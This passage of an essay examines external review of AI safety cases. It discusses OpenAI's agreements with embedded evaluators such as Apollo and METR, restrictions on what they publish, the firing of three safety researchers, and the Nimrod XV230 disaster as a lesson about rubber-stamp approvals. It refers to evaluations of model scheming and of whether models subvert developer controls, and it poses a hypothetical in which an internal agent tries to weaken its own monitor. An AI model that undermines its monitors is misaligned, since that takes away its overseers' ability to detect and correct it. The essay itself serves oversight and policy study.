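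Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", a big change from the company's earlier practice. Ten months before, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments as evaluations of the company's models and had not mentioned on-site access.

Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

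Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

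It is reasonable to treat new firms more cautiously, since an inexperienced evaluator might not recognise a trade secret. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, would presumably count as new. But a right to approve a report covers its conclusions as well as its secrets, so it is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control. A right to redact specific categories of information would protect Anthropic's secrets about as well.

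### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors put these promises into practice. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
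| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; perhaps a broader test of monitoring later | Published summaries give no length | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, approved staff | Findings, but nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
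| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Published summaries give no length | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Checkpoints are useful because a model can show a bad tendency in the middle of training and hide or lose it by the end.

Apollo's agreement is the closest to a review of a safety case for internal use. Under it, Apollo tests four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October, had already listed almost the same claims, as ones that every developer must be able to make. OpenAI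 deserves some credit for letting an evaluator decide so much of what to test.

METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than this. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen run, but the first phase does not cover problems in other runs or in how employees use the finished model.

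The restriction on Transluce matters most for internal use. If its staff find that OpenAI's tests missed something serious in a model the company never intends to release, they can tell OpenAI but not the public. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

None of this gives assessors the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor has access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She also thought that only two of the four could really talk to employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, responded to such criticism by saying that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

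OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, ITPro reports. Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He is still glad the assessments are happening, because nobody forced OpenAI to allow them and the questions are worth answering. Both judgments seem fair. An outsider with limited access to the training records can discover more than one with none, which is useful as long as readers don't mistake the result for a full review.

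### An employee tells Apollo something

The agreement with Apollo has a rule about conversations, and this rule could determine what the public learns. Suppose an employee believes that an internal agent tried to weaken the monitor overseeing it in October, and that her team reset the agent and did nothing further. If she is right, Apollo's third claim is false.

Apollo can speak freely only to OpenAI staff on a list that OpenAI has approved, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches an Apollo evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI would then know that the employee wanted to talk, and could probably guess why.

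OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restricts access to particular claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If an agent ran on a model outside the agreement, Apollo may not be able to see its logs. OpenAI can also withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what someone tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way.

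OpenAI then declines to attest. Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the employee said. A reader might learn that Apollo couldn't confirm the claim about internal use because OpenAI wouldn't attest to some relevant information. Apollo would write roughly the same sentence whether the employee was mistaken, the details were a genuine trade secret, or a model had attacked its own monitor.

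The rule has some justification, because employees can misremember or repeat rumours, and a company shouldn't have to see all of these in a public report. OpenAI also can't refuse in secret, which is better than the terms of the summer test.

But readers would learn less from each refusal if refusals were frequent. Suppose Apollo requests 20 attestations, 18 about harmless matters and two about serious ones. If OpenAI refuses three of the harmless requests to protect its methods, and both of the serious ones, readers will see five refusals without knowing which two concern serious matters. OpenAI could reduce the confusion by stating its reason for each refusal. Better still, someone independent could read the underlying record and confirm that the reason was genuine.

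Until then, the burden of proof should stay with the developer. If it won't attest to evidence about whether its models have attempted subversion, readers should treat the claim that the models haven't done so as unsupported.

### Three dismissals

Outsiders can learn from an employee only if she is willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

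In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

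The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they said in the letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking openly about safety.

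OpenAI's research leaders responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the letter described. They also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that they had never fired anyone for doing so, and that they remained committed to embedded assessors. They didn't say what the three had shared.

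Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone could break a rule about information while trying to help an investigation. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not discussing individual employees, but its silence leaves other employees guessing which conversations with METR could get them fired, so the cautious choice is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

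OpenAI could fix much of this by publishing what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish good-faith mistakes within those limits. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar "safe harbour" for evaluators, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Employees need this protection at least as much because they have more to lose. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the protected recipients.

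### Courts and security clearances

A contract can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential evidence, but a court can still order its disclosure. In 2020 an American federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security consultant's report on a data breach to customers who were suing over the breach. The consultant had worked under the direction of Capital One's lawyers, as the bank had arranged, but the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report for ordinary business reasons.

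OpenAI faces this risk because California's attorney general sued it on the day it announced its four assessors. He could ask a court for the 61-page report on its monitoring or for evaluators' notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements should require evaluators to tell the developer about any such demand, where the law allows, and to seek a protective order. Such an order restricts who can read the material, so a judge could see trade secrets without exposing them to competitors.

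A developer worried about lawsuits might want evaluators to put less in writing, which would make their review harder for others to check. The legal risk also falls unfairly on companies that volunteer for review, because a developer that never admits outside evaluators has no outside report for a court to demand. A law requiring assessments of every large developer would remove this disadvantage.

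The government controls some evidence, so private reviewers may be unable to see it even if the developer wants to share it. To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance from the government and usually must also need the information for their work. US law treats details of nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment they exist, even if a private company produced them, so an evaluator without a clearance can't properly grade a model's answers to questions about such designs. A few private evaluators could do this work, because an agency can sponsor a contractor for a clearance, but most don't have one.

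Besides the threat of prison for leaks, governments can rely on strict physical controls. In the most secure US facilities, visitors give up their phones, and cleared staff escort anyone without a clearance.

A clearance doesn't give an official the right to enter a company, however, and it can require her to withhold evidence from the developer. If she judges that a foreign intelligence service could defeat the coding agent's controls, she may be unable to explain why to the developer's engineers, most of whom have no clearance. They would have to decide whether to trust her conclusion without seeing the evidence, as readers of a redacted safety case already do.

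## What turns a review into a rubber stamp?

People who can't see the evidence behind a safety case have to rely on the reviewer's approval. The more often that reviewer would approve a bad case, the less the approval should reassure them. At worst, the approval is a rubber stamp, given whether or not the case is sound.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose developers submit 100 safety cases, of which 80 are sound. A reader who knows only this should be 80% confident that any given case is sound, and should be no more confident after learning that a reviewer approved all 100.

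Suppose 80 of 100 safety cases are sound. A lenient reviewer might approve 95% of the sound cases (76) and half of the unsound ones (10). Her approval would raise a reader's confidence that a case is sound from 80% to 76/86, or about 88%. A strict reviewer who approves 90% of the sound cases (72) and 10% of the unsound ones (2) would raise it to 72/74, or about 97%.

Suppose an equally strict colleague then reviews the 74 cases she passed. If his mistakes are independent of hers, he approves on average 64.8 of the sound cases and 0.2 of the unsound ones, and confidence that an approved case is sound rises to 64.8/65, or about 99.7%. If he makes the same mistakes she did, he approves all 74 cases and confidence doesn't change.

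| Review | Sound cases approved, of 80 | Unsound cases approved, of 20 | Confidence after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| One lenient reviewer | 76 | 10 | 88% |
| One strict reviewer | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Two strict reviewers, unrelated mistakes | 64.8 | 0.2 | 99.7% |
| Two strict reviewers, identical mistakes | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Real reviewers probably make some of the same mistakes. If the second reviewer approved half of the unsound cases that the first had missed, confidence in a case they both approved would reach about 98.5%.

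The starting figure of 80% may also be too high, because Buhl, Hilton and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. If only 20 of the 100 cases were sound, one strict reviewer would approve 18 of them and 8 unsound ones. A case she approved would then have only a 69% chance of being sound.

### Three signatures on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The danger came from design decisions the manufacturers had made between about 1969 and 1989.

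The Nimrod's safety case dated from 2001 to 2005. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the inquiry's executive summary, explains who did what. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team managed the work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

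BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately didn't tell them how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team didn't read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

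A careful reader with access to the aircraft could have found some of the errors. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several. Anyone who trusted the safety case would have believed that the area around the duct had a system to detect and put out fires, but it had none. They would also have believed that the duct carried hot air only during engine start, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. BAE put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational fleet was having about one leak a fortnight.

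The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base could have corrected these mistakes, but they had no part in writing the safety case and very few of them knew it existed. Many of those who did work on the case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, available on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly.

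Three organisations accepted the work, but their signatures together gave little more assurance than one would have. QinetiQ hadn't read the reports, so it would have signed whatever BAE had written. The ministry may have thought its own checking was less necessary because it had an independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were worth keeping. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. He also wanted an independent authority to regulate military aviation, and the government set one up. He recommended calling the documents "risk cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. That name doesn't seem to have lasted, since the Military Aviation Authority's manual still defines a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe.

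Involving the people who use the system would help an AI developer. Any of the 3,000 employees with the coding agent could probably tell a reviewer which version was running on their computer. Bringing the writing of safety cases in-house wouldn't help much, because developers already write their own.

### Can a reviewer argue the opposite?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, which she thinks care alone won't fix. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret unclear evidence as support. They would look in different places if they set out to show that it was unsafe. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about military safety cases, which he called self-fulfilling prophecies.

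In the coding-agent case, the author naturally counts the monitor's success in catching planted actions as support for the safety case, while someone trying to prove the agent dangerous would ask whether the monitor also catches actions that nobody planted.

One reply to Leveson is that a reviewer can be told to argue the opposite, as Barrett's team did when it wrote counter-cases. Clymer and colleagues, in an influential early paper on AI safety cases, suggested reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. This objection seems weak if the ministry was rejecting Haddon-Cave's version. His risk case was a safety case with a new name and a better focus, whereas an opposing argument is a separate document by someone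 trying to refute the safety case.

More seriously, people can play the role of critic without meaning it. QinetiQ was supposed to give independent advice, but according to the inquiry it didn't ask a single intelligent question at the key meetings. A critic needs time, evidence and some reason to care about missing a flaw.

Arguing the opposite also can't change which tests the developer chose to run before the review began. A reviewer who can only reinterpret the results may have little to work with, so the reply to Leveson is much stronger if the reviewer can also demand new tests.

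### Before use, at each expansion, or afterwards

Outside reviews have mostly come late. METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research came out in May 2026, about three months after the release of the model it covered. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* appeared in April 2026 and covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The public learned in October what METR and Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's monitoring system as of July.

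The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests had finished before broad internal use of a model. One company said they had, one said they finished afterwards, and one said only the tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence finished beforehand. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another applied the same requirements as for a release. The answers are somewhat old, because OpenAI said in its reply that none of its models had reached the Critical level. They also concern tests, which are only part of a review.

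A review is easiest to act on before the agent is in use, because nobody depends on it yet. But the reviewer has no record of how the agent behaves in real work and may have very little time. Anthropic, for example, allowed 24 hours for Mythos Preview.

A reviewer can read the logs of what the agent did once staff are using it, but by then 3,000 people rely on it and the harm may already have happened. Staff who have had no trouble may also start to think, like the people who worked on the Nimrod, that it's safe anyway. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warns of the "apologetic safety case", whose writers gather whatever evidence they have because changing the system has become too expensive. A case that a developer writes after its employees have come to depend on an agent could easily become one.

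Reviewing each expansion is a compromise. Suppose 50 employees each run ten sessions a day with the coding agent for five days, and it does nothing harmful in those 2,500 sessions. If the monitoring would have caught any harm, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one harmful action in 830 sessions. But 3,000 employees working at the same pace for 60 days would run 1.8 million sessions, which could include almost 2,200 harmful actions at that rate.

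A quiet trial therefore can't show that wide use is safe, but it's still useful. Before 60 times as many people have the agent, the reviewer can find out whether the monitor covers every session and whether anyone reads its alerts. This only works if the developer keeps the logs. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only one company clearly said that it kept all inputs and outputs from internal use for at least 30 days.

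The most practical schedule is probably a short review before anyone uses the agent, with tight limits on its permissions, and a fuller review before each large expansion. Later reviews can check whether the earlier conclusions still hold.

### When an approval should lapse

A reviewer approves a particular system in a particular setting, and the approval should end when either changes enough to matter. The table lists the main changes that should end approval for the coding agent.

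| Change | Example | What the case no longer supports |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Staff receive a version that has had more training | That the agent rarely attempts harm |
| New tools | The agent can now change live servers | That limited permissions cap the damage |
| Wider access | Contractors start using the agent | That its users and their tasks are the ones the author considered |
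| Incident | The monitor misses a harmful action in real use | That the monitor catches nearly everything |

The reviewer doesn't have to start again each time. If only the tools have changed, she can concentrate on the permissions and on any test that assumed the old ones. Meanwhile, staff can go back to the last approved arrangement. After an incident, though, there may be no safe arrangement to go back to, because the old approval may have rested on the same mistake.

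The Nimrod fleet had such an incident in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another of the aircraft, XV227. The ministry's team was still working on the safety case, and Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". The aircraft kept flying, and the team classed the fire hazard as tolerable.

An approval should also have an expiry date, so that the agent stops if nobody renews it. People who want to use the agent then have a reason to arrange the next review. Otherwise, the agent keeps running until somebody notices a change and acts on it.

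According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind instead sets its alert thresholds so that if a model stays below one, the company can assume that models it develops before the next regular test are also below the dangerous level. This avoids a lot of testing, and the safety margin may be large enough, but it applies a favourable result to models that nobody has tested yet.

Some of a review's conclusions should expire sooner than others. Charnock and colleagues point out that findings about a developer's monitoring can go out of date quickly, because the developer keeps changing the monitoring as its internal use of AI changes.

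Too many reviews can also produce rubber stamps. If a panel had to review every small edit to the agent, it would soon be approving each one in a few minutes. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. A simple program could check every day that the version in use is the one the developer tested, leaving people free to examine the changes that need judgement.

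### Advice or a veto?

An advisory reviewer tells the decision-maker what is wrong with the safety case, but the decision-maker can still go ahead with using the model internally. A reviewer with binding power can prevent this.

An adviser can be honest more easily than a reviewer with a veto. A reviewer whose "no" would take a tool away from 3,000 people may start looking for reasons to say "yes", while an adviser can call the argument weak without shutting anything down. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports were advisory, and Anthropic still corrected several errors. But a company can revise a report much more easily than it can give up a useful model, so an adviser probably has the least influence when the stakes are highest. In the Gujarat experiment, too, polluters responded to honest audits mainly where they expected the regulator to act.

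A company can give a reviewer's advice more weight without making it fully binding by treating a refusal as final unless a named executive overrules it in writing. For the coding agent, that executive would have to write that she knew about the version mismatch and accepted the risk. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish which of an outside assessor's recommendations they will adopt and how, and then to report on their progress, which would make an executive's decision to ignore the mismatch public.

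Both kinds of reviewer need to know what their signature means. One person may be confirming that the case fairly describes the agent as far as they know, another that the case meets the company's policy, and another that they accept the remaining risk. Readers may take any of these as full approval. QinetiQ never clarified its role in the Nimrod work.

Approval by default can also turn a review into a rubber stamp. If the agent goes live unless someone objects within 24 hours, a reviewer who is ill or busy has in effect approved it. Under that rule, a reviewer whose decisions are binding could be a weaker check than an adviser whose comments the company must wait for.

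### Taking a concern higher

The team that runs the agent might do nothing after the reviewer reports the version mismatch. Charnock and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with a senior employee responsible for safety, then goes to the board or a similar oversight body, and finally to the government.

The senior employee can act fastest. He knows the system and could have staff back on the tested version by the afternoon. Charnock and colleagues would make him formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the company's response, so he couldn't later say that someone else was responsible. But he may report to the same executives who want the agent in use.

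The board can overrule those executives, though it will take longer. It should receive the reviewer's report as well as management's account of it. In the Nimrod review, the ministry and QinetiQ relied on what BAE told them in meetings, and BAE left out the most important part.

Charnock and colleagues propose that, as embedded assessments mature, a government body be brought in for particularly serious concerns that the company has failed to resolve. At present this might achieve little, because few officials can stop a model's internal use and the reviewer's contract could prevent her from handing over confidential evidence. Developers who want this step to be effective should allow for it in advance in their agreements with reviewers.

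The escalation ladder can delay a decision. If each of its three steps takes two weeks, the agent will run for another six weeks, about half of the three months the case covers. Each step needs a deadline. If the concern is serious, the disputed use should also stop during the appeal, and a reviewer who thinks harm is imminent should be able to skip to the last step.

### What a refusal costs

A veto can be expensive. Suppose the coding agent saves each of its 3,000 users an hour a day and repeating the tests takes 15 working days. Suspending the agent for that long would lose 45,000 hours of work, worth $6.75 million at $150 an hour.

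If the version mismatch raises the chance of a $1 billion breach by one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 million, and the suspension seems to cost more than it saves. If it raises the chance by one in 100, the expected loss is $10 million, and the suspension is worth it. Nobody can currently measure the risk from a model well enough to tell these cases apart. The company would also pay the whole cost of the delay but perhaps only part of the cost of the breach, so its managers are likely to judge the suspension too expensive more often than they should.

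Some refusals are mistakes. In the example, the two strict reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would refuse about 15 of the 80 sound cases. Delay can also reduce safety, for instance if the company's safety researchers need the agent for their own work or if staff switch to a tool with weaker monitoring.

The pressure on a reviewer comes largely from timing. If a reviewer causes a delay, everyone notices at once and knows who is responsible, whereas a bad approval may do no harm for years. In the years before XV230 was lost, the part of the ministry that supported the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that people who wanted to get ahead used to have to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013),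 a speech to the oil and gas industry, described a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions.

A reviewer with more options than yes or no will feel less of this pressure. She could let the staff keep the agent but move them back to the version the developer tested. If the older version saves them 54 minutes a day instead of 60, using it for three weeks costs $675,000, a tenth of the cost of a suspension. She could also remove the agent's access to live servers or postpone the next expansion. She would then suspend the agent fully only when none of these is enough.

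### Signs of a real review

Outsiders usually can't watch a review, but they can ask whether the reviewer has ever refused anything. The strict reviewer in the earlier example approves 74 cases in 100, so she would approve 20 in a row only about one time in 400. The lenient reviewer would do so about one time in 20. A long run of approvals is therefore suspicious, but it may only mean that authors fix their cases after informal comments and submit the ones that are ready. A useful record would therefore include the drafts the reviewer sent back.

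Changes to the case are another good sign, particularly if outsiders can compare the versions. METR made this possible when it published both of its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report. But an author can satisfy a reviewer by softening a claim while the company carries on as before. It's more convincing if the company also changed its behavior, for example by cutting the agent's permissions or delaying its rollout to more staff.

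Published dissent is harder to fake because someone has to put their name to it. The two reviews that accompanied Anthropic's pilot report, for example, included criticisms. Readers should also check whether the developer answered the criticisms, since a company could publish them and then ignore them.

Reviewers can provide some evidence that they aren't rubber-stamping a case by writing down, before they open it, what would make them refuse it. If a reviewer can't think of anything, her approval is a rubber stamp by definition. If she lists a version mismatch and then approves a case that has one, she will have to explain why.

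All these signs can be manipulated. A reviewer who wants to look strict can refuse a few unimportant cases. A more direct test is to plant mistakes. Someone outside the review team could take a sound case, change the evidence so that the tests cover the wrong version of the model, and submit it along with the real ones. If the reviewer approved five out of ten such cases, readers would have a rough estimate of how lenient she is. The estimate would probably be too favourable to her, because people can only plant the kinds of mistake they have already thought of.
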